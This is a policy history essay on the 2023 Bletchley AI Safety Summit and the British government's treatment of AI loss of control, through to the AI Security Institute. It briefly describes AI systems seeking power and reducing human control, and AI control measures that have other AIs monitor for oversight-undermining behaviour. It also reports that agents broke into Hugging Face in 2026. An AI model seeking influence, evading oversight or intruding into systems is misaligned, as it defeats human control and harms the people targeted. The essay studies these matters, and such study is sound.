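On 25 September 2023, five weeks before the Bletchley summit, the British government named loss of control as one of the summit's two main subjects. It remained a subject at every later stage, but British officials tended to state the danger more strongly in texts they controlled than in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had to accept.

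### Who set the agenda

Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, the prime minister's representatives, led the preparations from 10 August. Black had been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20 (the official who negotiates for a leader before a summit). According to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, Clifford was one of the only people from the private sector ever to receive such a diplomatic role. Black also had a fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, but this doesn't connect him with existential-risk research because the school was separate from FHI.

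On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, beginning with a shared understanding of frontier risks and ending with a showcase of AI's benefits. It gave only one example of a danger, wider access to information that could undermine biosecurity, and did not mention loss of control. Three days later it explained the Taskforce's new name with examples of cyber and biological misuse. The government was still publicly describing frontier risk as misuse, although Clifford had already talked in June about systems that humans might struggle to control.

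The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on 25 September, listed loss of control alongside misuse. Officials said they had left out bias, misinformation and mass automation because the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on such harms, and the white paper would deal with them at home. Joe White, the technology envoy, gave reporters the same reason for Sunak's choice of subject. No other forum had made loss of control a main subject, so it suited a host looking for a gap. This explains only why the subject was available, and officials did not say who had proposed it.

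Most of the public consultation came after that choice. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a roundtable with civil society groups shortly before the objectives came out, but the four main partner events, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society, ran from 11 to 25 October. In its summary of 24 events, the UK government reported that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks on the agenda and also raised deepfakes, job losses, bias and autonomous weapons. Officials cautioned that a view in the summary might have come from a single participant and that nobody had tested whether the others shared it.

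Outside advisers seem to have had more effect on the summit's results than on its choice of risks. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) described behind-the-scenes work by the Carnegie Endowment, the American policy institute he then led. He wrote that its staff had argued for an international panel of scientists and for testing models before release, and had helped sketch out an AI institute. He did not list the focus on loss of control among their contributions. He had an interest in claiming credit, and Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended much the same on testing in May.

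### From the introduction to the Declaration

In the September introduction, officials described misuse in much more detail than loss of control, the other main risk. They illustrated misuse with biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems, and warned of loss of life. They wrote one sentence on loss of control, about risks from advanced systems that Britain would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", without giving an example or saying what would happen if control failed. A diplomat new to the subject could not have worked out the danger from this. The discussion paper explained it more fully a month later.

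The UK government published the programme on 16 October. Four of the eight roundtables planned for the first day were about risks, and one of those four was on loss of control, which had previously been half of the summit's stated focus. Delegates would discuss "whether and how" very advanced AI could lead to loss of control, a doubt that officials did not express about misuse, the subject of another session. The other two risk sessions covered unpredictable leaps in capability and a mix of elections, bias, crime and inequality. Three weeks earlier, officials had wanted to leave similar subjects to other forums.

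By then the government was also negotiating a joint statement. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg that Sunak wanted countries to agree that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". They had seen a draft dated 16 October, which officials hoped to settle by 25 October. They also reported that the European Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's own AI legislation, with attention to cyberattacks and to the control of advanced systems.

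Readers can compare the draft with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the version that countries accepted on 1 November.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" them | "Substantial risks may arise from" them |
| What the control problem is | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
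| Worst outcome | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Models whose developers have a special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

Sunak got the word "catastrophic", but the description of how control might be lost became much milder. In the draft, an AI system might itself try to gain power, as Bostrom and the officials' discussion paper had argued. In the final text, control might be lost by accident. A government that thought AI systems had no goals of their own could accept this wording but would have had trouble with the draft. The Declaration uses neither the phrase "loss of control" nor the word "existential".

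Nobody has said publicly who asked for the change. Clifford told MPs a week later that he would not discuss the content of the negotiations, but said that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious, and that open-source models and the breadth of the word "safety" had raised some of the largest unanswered questions (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee). Britain's own drafters may have toned the sentence down before anyone objected.

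Sunak introduced the summit's themes in a speech on 26 October. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, a post on the alignment forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". His wording was close to the white paper's "low probability", which officials had dropped from the papers they published that week. He was concerned about the worst case but thought it improbable, which was roughly the government's position in March, though he now thought it deserved an international meeting.

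### Who was in the room

The government had planned for about 100 participants, but about 150 came. Clifford said the places would be split roughly equally among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

The UK government listed 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry bodies, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organizations as attending. GovAI is on the list, but FHI, CSER and the University of Cambridge are not. The list names only organizations, so someone from FHI could have attended under the University of Oxford's name, and GovAI's Anton Korinek could have attended for the University of Virginia, where he held his chair.

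Five more organizations were from the wider network: CLTR, Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Together with GovAI, they made up 7% of the 86, or 13% of the academic and civil society list. With RAND, Apollo Research and the AI safety company Conjecture, the total would be about a tenth. That is a large share for a small field, given that some countries had no university on the list. But at least six organizations known mainly for work on rights, bias or accountability also had places, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

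Companies had far more seats. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry bodies and found that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

The organizers had settled the summit's scope and programme before most delegates arrived, and the main discussions took place behind closed doors. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, quoted Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, who found the important decisions "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, was much more pleased with the event, but he saw it as a place for groundwork rather than for making policy. Jess Whittlestone, who attended for CLTR, told Perrigo she thought the summit had not left enough time to reach more agreement on open-source models.

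### Roundtable 3: loss of control

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the session on loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of session summaries, contains the fullest public record of it. Officials published the summaries the same day, after discussing the points with each chair. Britain issued them as summit chair and specified that they were not government policy, and they do not attribute any remark to a delegate.

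The summary opens with three reasons for reassurance about the systems of 2023: they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time toward a goal, and had little ability to act in the real world. It adds that future models were likely to improve in all three respects. A system that seemed highly intelligent might also decide differently from a person and, without enough supervision, might consider actions that its developers had neither foreseen nor intended.

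The judgment was that current models did not present an existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. For future models, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat if they were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled.

The Government Office for Science had used the same phrase, with the same three conditions, in its annex a week earlier. Officials, who had to publish eight summaries within hours, probably reused the sentence, though the delegates may have read the annex and agreed with it. Either way, the wording came from a British paper to which two CSER researchers had contributed, so the summary is poor evidence that the world's experts reached this conclusion independently at Bletchley.

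The next point went further than anything in the October papers. It was that stronger near-term action might be suitable to reduce the risk, including tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause". People could enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. Success would depend on compliance and on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting around the rules.

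This fell far short of the immediate halt that the pause letter had called for in March. The summary does not specify a date, a model size or an enforcement body. But the British government, which had called regulation of foundation models "premature" seven months earlier, was now publishing the idea in an official document, though not as its own view. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran Inflection AI, took a similar position outside the session. He opposed a pause on the next generation of models but told reporters that the industry might have to consider one seriously within about five years.

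Only the last point deals with people voluntarily handing control to machines. It calls for society to avoid overreliance on AI, on the grounds that some decisions should not go to an AI system. It also calls for more testing in secure conditions and more research on how loss of control could happen. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote that the delegates had resolved to define a set of decisions that should not go to AI. That overstates the summary, which contains no list of such decisions and no commitment to write one.

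The reassurance about existing systems was reasonable in November 2023 but soon became outdated. Cuéllar wrote that an unnamed private-sector delegate expected that, at some point between 2025 and 2030, systems would pose a risk of rogue behavior that humans might find hard to control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 planned together and acted against a real organization. They were well short of an existential threat, but they did not fit the roundtable's description of AI that cannot plan or act.

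### Roundtable 4: an existential threat to democracy

Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute chaired the session on AI and society. Its summary describes the societal risks of existing frontier AI models as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The session on loss of control had found no existential risk in the same models.

The two summaries use "existential" for different things, so they do not contradict each other. Teo's session discussed a future threat to humanity, while Schaake's discussed institutions and rights that AI might destroy while people lived on. A country that lost its democracy and later recovered it would not have suffered an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defined one. A permanent, worldwide loss of democracy might count, since it could drastically reduce what humanity can become, but Schaake's summary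 does not claim that AI will cause this.

Even so, the choice of word was probably deliberate. US vice president Kamala Harris used it the same way at the American embassy in London that day, when she asked whether an old man losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential for him". Calling current harms existential gave them a claim to the attention that ministers were giving to extinction.

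The sessions also proposed different remedies. Schaake's session wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, to measure social effects when they test models, and to give citizens a say. Governments could have started on these steps at once, because they did not depend on predicting future models. Pausing development, the boldest idea from Teo's session, would have required a new agreement among rivals.

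Loss of control also came up indirectly in other sessions. The session for scientists, chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, recommended designs that were safe from the start, with off switches that nobody could remove. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances. According to the session's summary, AI will bring more surprises as investment grows, and developers should not skip or rush safety tests because of its promised benefits. Having a Chinese scientist chair the session made it harder to dismiss the subject as a Western preoccupation.

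### The chair's summary

On 2 November the UK government published its own account of the whole meeting, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Officials wrote that participants had recognized misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". The summary restored the full phrase "loss of control", which was missing from the statement the countries had accepted a day earlier.

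In the next paragraph, officials reported a range of views about which risks should come first. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, unless participants agreed that the three dangers were pressing but disagreed about whether other risks were more pressing. The summary is weaker evidence than the Declaration of what other governments believed, because it was Britain's reading of the discussions, whereas countries had negotiated the Declaration line by line.

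Officials toned down the previous day's two boldest ideas. Schaake had spoken of an "existential threat" to democracy, but they suggested only that societal risks might pose an "urgent" threat. They also listed eight more ambitious proposals to discuss at later summits, but left out the pause. The closest alternatives were requiring developers to prove some models safe before release, government testing early in training, and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

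A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers repeated the sentence about the three pressing risks and credited the Taskforce's demonstrations and the discussion paper with informing the delegates. They wrote that attendees had "learned of the impact and urgency" of these risks. That wording treats the danger as fact, whereas the discussion paper had called catastrophic loss of control "hotly disputed".

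Clifford's explanation to MPs was more modest. He said that AI safety came down to two questions: what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and how far their actions match the user's intentions. On more catastrophic risks, he described people giving AI control of more and more social and economic processes. This was a much simpler version of Christiano's slow handover, and Clifford did not mention machines that seek power.

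### What the countries agreed to

The summit produced three agreements, and fewer countries joined as the commitments became more practical.

| | Bletchley Declaration | "State of the Science" report | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | All the countries attending | Ten countries and the EU |
| China | Joined | Joined | Absent |
| Companies | None | None | Ten, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
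| What they undertook | To study frontier risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024 | To support a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio and nominate experts to advise it | To work toward independent tests of new models before and after release |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | A subject for the experts to assess | Not mentioned |

The countries that joined the Declaration agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that developers of the most powerful models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The Declaration included no limits on what companies could build, no common rules, and no means of enforcement. The countries would develop "respective" policies, and they recognized that their approaches might differ. New Zealand, which was on the list of confirmed guests, did not join until October 2024.

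The testing arrangement covered a smaller group, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the EU. Governments would "plan", depending on their circumstances, to build their own capacity to test models for risks to national security, safety and society. In June, companies had promised Britain early access to their models, and Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the new arrangement differed. The clearest change was that more governments and companies had taken part.

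Cuéllar wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had also signed the testing commitment. That conflicts with the official statement, which names none of them, and with Clifford's evidence to MPs. Clifford said the organizers had always meant the session for "like-minded" countries, and China had taken part in a parallel meeting of ministers the same day. Western AI companies did not serve customers in China, and Chinese ones did not serve customers abroad, so he saw little reason to test them together. He also thought it inappropriate to discuss such intrusive security tests with a country that did not cooperate with Britain on security.

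China's exclusion mattered more for loss of control than for misuse. Each government has its own reasons to stop its criminals from using AI to build weapons, and Clifford thought China's controls on its companies were already stricter than anything in the West. But a system that escaped human control could harm people in any country, whichever government had tested it, and a pause like the one Roundtable 3 discussed would have needed China's participation. Clifford hoped that standards would converge over time. He told the committee that in the summer he and his colleagues would have settled for putting AI safety on the international agenda.

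## Whether the focus on extreme risks crowded out other harms

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society groups, unions and individual experts sent Rishi Sunak an open letter that called the event "a missed opportunity". Officials had already decided to leave bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other forums. The signatories thought these harms deserved priority because AI was already causing them.

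Critics of the summit claimed that talk of extinction diverted attention from existing harms, that the organizers excluded the people who suffer those harms, and that ministers delayed regulating existing systems. These claims need different kinds of evidence, because one could be true and another false. For example, a government could keep unions out of a meeting and still pass a law that protects workers.

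### The critics and their arguments

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute blamed the large AI companies for the focus on extreme risks. In a statement the Science Media Centre released to journalists, she said the idea of a machine that threatens humanity was unrealistic and was "serving as a distraction technique" that drew attention away from the decisions of the people and firms building AI.

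Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, was more worried about the government. He feared that a narrow range of interests might capture the Taskforce's agenda, and said that alignment offered "a false solution to an imaginary problem". *Nature* had urged people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article responding to the editorial.

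The open letter was more specific about the harms. It described workers fired by algorithm, people refused fair loans because of their postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime. The signatories also objected that the companies behind the "frontier" systems were seeking to shape the rules. The letter was organized by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty and the main American union federation among the signatories.

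The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had raised the problem of scope before officials settled it. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, sorted AI harms into four kinds:

- accidents, such as a hiring system that discriminates by mistake
- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation
- harms in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions for the people who help to build AI
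- structural harms, such as market power in a few companies

They warned that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would in practice leave out every existing system. The summit's definition of frontier AI, published 18 days later, partly met this objection because it included the best models of the time. It did not answer their other argument, that an old model can do damage in a new setting because harm depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is.

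*Future Proof*, the centers' 2021 advice to ministers, gave a list of AI dangers that was closer to the Ada Lovelace Institute's than to the two risks officials chose for Bletchley. Davies and Birtwistle did not want ministers to ignore extreme risks. They said that safety "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing, accountability and public involvement help with many dangers at once.

A later version of the complaint, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in 2025, is less conciliatory. In the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accepted that long-term risks matter but objected to longtermism, which they defined as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. By that reasoning, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. They concluded that work on present and future harms could in theory be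 complementary, but that longtermism is designed to let future harms override present ones.

British officials did not try to weigh future lives against present ones, and they published no calculation of that kind. The criticism applies better to some of the philosophy behind existential-risk research than to the government's stated reasons.

Müller and Spielkamp also argued that extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it does not. But this argument leaves out the cost of precautions. The licenses that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in July 2023, or the pause discussed at Bletchley, would have cost the leading companies money long before anyone knew whether AI would stay under control.

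The companies also disagreed with one another. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to Bletchley to argue for a much more optimistic view. Like the critics, Clegg warned that month that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. A company that releases open models has reason to fear rules based on catastrophic risks, so calling extinction risk a distraction can also serve its business interests.

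### Effects on public concern

The best experiments on distraction are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable result afterwards.

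The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on catastrophic risks, one on immediate harms and one on the benefits of AI. The fourth read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

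Reading headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the group that read no headlines.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Likelihood of those harms | Impact of those harms |
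|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Up 0.18 on a 5-point scale | None reported | None reported |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in Britain | None reported | Up 0.36 on a 10-point scale | Down 0.42 on a 10-point scale |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Up 0.12 on a 5-point scale; up 0.14 on a 10-point scale | Up 0.07 on a 10-point scale | Up 0.11 on a 10-point scale |

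Only one of these changes, the rise of 0.18, remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It counts against the distraction theory, since people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about AI's present harms. Every group in the June study thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the one result that fits the critics' theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and disappeared in the larger June study. But the June study was only in the United States, while the May study also included British participants. The published May results do not separate the two countries, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

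Hoes and Gilardi's title is firmer than their text, where they write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. The participants also read only five headlines each, which is very different from months of coverage.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) as campaigners who want the public to press for AI regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the extinction warnings of 2023 probably didn't hold the public's attention well enough to displace much concern about other harms.

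Evidence on the media is weaker. Hoes and Gilardi cite an analysis of British headlines to support their claim that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential-risk themes, but that doesn't show what editors would have printed otherwise. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings of spring 2023, but interest in AI was rising generally, so these searches might have risen even more without the warnings.

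### Effects on government priorities

People answering a survey can say they are very worried about both extinction and bias, but a minister has a limited number of officials and a two-day summit has a limited number of sessions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, concludes that the Zurich experiments weigh against a simple theory that extreme risks distract individuals from other harms, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

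*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests step by step the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In one version, such talk produced hype and investment, which then drew attention away from those harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. It accepts that distraction could happen when people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down existing harms.

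The Bletchley papers only partly fit that description. The UK government wrote that its choice of subject was "not to minimise the wider societal risks". Its discussion paper put societal harms such as bias and lost jobs first, and included a heading on the concentration of market power, one of the open letter's main concerns.

The summit was less balanced, since only one of its four sessions on risks, Marietje Schaake's, was mainly about society. According to the UK government's summaries, two of the later sessions also called for work on existing risks, but as one item among many. So the emphasis on extreme risk left less time for bias and jobs than a summit on AI harms in general would have. Stilgoe nevertheless said he was "pleasantly surprised" by the Bletchley Declaration, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, because it covered a broader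 range of risks than he had expected.

Leaving bias to other forums was reasonable for a single summit, but it helped people affected by biased systems only if someone else was acting on their behalf. In Britain, existing regulators had that task, and they were applying the white paper without new legislation.

There is also no sign that the money for the Taskforce's safety testing came from research on discrimination. When Hogarth turned the Taskforce to safety testing, that work displaced the growth program. The government said that the new AI Safety Institute would examine bias and disinformation. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, later dropped bias but still monitors AI's effects on jobs and information.

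Foundations in the United States increased their funding for groups that work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. On the summit's first day, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety research. This may well show that extreme risks attract outsized funding, but a donor worried about extinction would not necessarily have given the money to civil rights groups instead.

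In September 2023, spokespeople for CSER and CLTR rejected the idea that the groups ignored present harms, saying both worked on risks ranging from near-term to long-term. There is some support for this in a briefing CLTR had published the month before with CETaS, a security research center at the Alan Turing Institute. CETaS and CLTR (2023) warned that delay could allow AI risks to become widespread harms to individuals and groups. They also worried that public fear might stop Britain from adopting useful AI.

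After the summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER told The Oxford Scientist that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract" from work on fairness, privacy and human rights. These statements show what the groups believed and studied, but not what they pressed ministers to do. The paper CLTR is known to have presented in Downing Street was about frontier models.

### Who was missing from the summit

The complaint about exclusion has the best evidence. The open letter called civil society's involvement "selective and limited" rather than nonexistent, and the guest list supports that description. It included several groups that study bias and accountability, among them the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter. But these groups are made up of researchers and advocates, and the letter was mainly about the workers and communities affected by AI.

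Kate Bell of the TUC said unions had been denied proper representation when AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired. Stephanie Hare wrote in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of expert views from the defence think tank RUSI, that the official events before the summit could not replace the expertise of unions, civil liberties organizations and children's rights groups. A commentary from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argued that narrowing the range of experts had never made a dangerous technology safer.

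Vidushi Marda of REAL ML asked why most of the civil society guests came from the United States and Britain if the conversation was global. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues more broadly that rich countries treat existential risk as the most important danger while people in poorer ones already suffer harm. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage before language models existed.

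The UK government replied that a useful discussion had to be small, and that hundreds of people had taken part in its consultation events. Most of these events took place after officials had chosen the subject, so it was easier for participants to comment on the agenda than to change it.

It is harder to show that the focus on extinction caused the exclusion. Ministers were already consulting business first before Sunak announced the summit. On 2 June, for example, the government publicized a Downing Street roundtable with companies. So a summit on AI and productivity might have had much the same guests.

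### Regulation of existing systems

Ministers had already ruled out new legislation for the time being in the March white paper, before they took up extreme risk. This weakens the claim that the focus on extreme risks delayed regulation. Many of the people who warned about catastrophe then called for new laws, such as licensing and liability rules, but ministers did not introduce those either.

Sunak was cautious about regulating AI to address either extreme risks or present harms. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Gill (2023) credited him with wanting to understand the technology before regulating it, but accepted that this might frustrate people worried about present harms. After the summit, the UK government continued to leave AI to existing regulators, and noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported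 this approach. Ministers were not proposing to regulate the companies' current products, so the companies did not need to invoke extinction to avoid British regulation.

The United States showed that a government could act on both extreme risks and other harms. In the week of the summit, President Biden issued an executive order that covered safety tests for advanced models along with fraud, privacy, civil rights and workers. American officials had heard the same warnings from the same scientists and company heads. One comparison cannot rule out that the focus on extreme risks distracted British ministers, but it suggests that their reluctance to regulate mattered more than their interest in extinction.

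The critics had a stronger case about the government's own use of AI. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group told Cantwell-Corn that public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. A researcher quoted by King's College London said that AI was helping to run welfare benefits, social housing and migration, often without much transparency or risk assessment, and that the police minister had just endorsed facial recognition. Ministers could have published assessments of these systems without an international agreement or a new regulator.

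Parliament also worried about distraction. In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords (2024) treated near-term security, catastrophic, existential and societal risks separately. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. Its near-term security risks included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, which overlap more with the summit's concern about misuse than with the open letter's concern about work and discrimination.

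The one measurable delay was to the UK government's response to the white paper consultation. On 31 October 2023 the government still promised to respond "later this year", but it did not do so until February 2024. The department responsible had also been running the summit and setting up the AI Safety Institute, which may have slowed it down. Since the response proposed no new law, the delay probably made little difference to anyone harmed by an existing system.

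## What lasted after the summit

Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Rishi Sunak's in July 2024, eight months after the Bletchley summit, and Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Neither Starmer nor Burnham had a stake in Sunak's project, so their treatment of it is a fair test of how deep the 2023 change went. Both kept the testing body and the official concern about loss of control. Starmer's ministers dropped the work on bias, and neither government passed the frontier AI law that Labour had promised.

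### The institute and its leaders

The Taskforce became AISI in November 2023, with Ian Hogarth remaining as chair and £100 million of public money. In January 2025 TIME reported that this was around ten times the budget of the equivalent American body. The gap has narrowed only slightly. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American body gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year for AISI. If the original £100 million covered five years, as the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence understood, AISI's yearly budget has about tripled.

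By May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was about to open an office in San Francisco. Four people led the research.

- Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had helped to found GovAI while it was still part of FHI.
- Geoffrey Irving, a research director, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind.
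- Chris Summerfield, a research director, was an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience.
- Yarin Gal stayed on as a research director from the Taskforce.

Only Leung came from the centers, but her post was more senior than any their former staff had held in the Taskforce. She told TIME that only governments had the legitimacy to make the pivotal decisions about AI, a view close to GovAI's founding concern. She may be part of the reason the institute kept studying loss of control after ministers changed its name, though the published documents do not show who made that choice.

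By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public release. CEPA, an American think tank, put the total at more than 30 by the summer of 2026. It also reported that AISI had found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only body outside the United States that could examine it.

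These are real achievements for a government body that did not exist three years earlier, but outsiders have trouble judging them. TIME noted that AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

Other governments copied the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted similar bodies in ten other countries, some of which Britain had helped set up. Before 2023 the centers had asked ministers to track AI progress and hire specialists, and Britain now had a permanent institution that did both.

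Burnham tested its permanence on his first day, when he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, nearer to the prime minister. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganize at random, and Matt Clifford, Sunak's former adviser, called the decision "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

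In the same reorganization, Burnham left the testing to AISI and created a new AI Taskforce to pursue growth and better public services, which was roughly the original purpose of Sunak's Taskforce.

### What the new name changed

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and gave it a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, quoted Hogarth as saying that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

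Hogarth was only partly right. The Taskforce had also recruited people to test AI's effects on society, and AISI had invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces bias in transport and emergency services. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether anyone in government would now deal with such harms.

The change suited the second Trump administration, which had just taken office. That week Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which dealt largely with inclusion and sustainability. Kyle spoke of using AI to grow the economy. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tested, to explore using its Claude assistant in public services.

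In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa found that AISI had also changed its public language, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropping references to unequal outcomes. She reported that Britain and the United States had unsuccessfully proposed renaming the international network of institutes as well.

The renaming's effect on AISI's loss-of-control work was less clear. Meyer thought AISI no longer appeared to be focusing on loss of control, and he asked Hogarth why. Rachovitsa argued that AISI now worked only on security risks, which she defined as threats from outside attackers and malicious users. Under that definition, a model that escapes its own developer's control would fall outside AISI's remit.

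AISI did keep the subject. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, it published an account of its work on protecting people from advanced AI. The House of Lords Library drew on that account to describe two teams:

- The control team designs and tests ways to stop an AI system from undermining human oversight. In one arrangement, other AI systems watch for suspicious behavior and people audit whatever they flag.
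- The alignment team funds research into training methods that reward the behavior people want. It looks for methods that need little human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything that a very capable system does.

Oxford philosophers had described the danger, and both teams treat it as an engineering problem. The control team's work is useful even if researchers never find out how to give a machine the right goals, because it prepares for systems whose goals are wrong.

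The renaming therefore brought AISI closer to the two subjects officials had chosen for Bletchley, misuse and loss of control. Bias had always been less central to its work. Dropping bias does not prove that existential-risk researchers had captured the institute, because a government that cared mainly about crime, growth and good relations with Trump would also have dropped it. Such a government had less obvious reason to keep the work on loss of control, so the survival of that work is better evidence that the idea had taken hold inside the institute.

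### "Loss of control" in official use

The phrase that governments had left out of the Bletchley Declaration became ordinary official language over the next three years.

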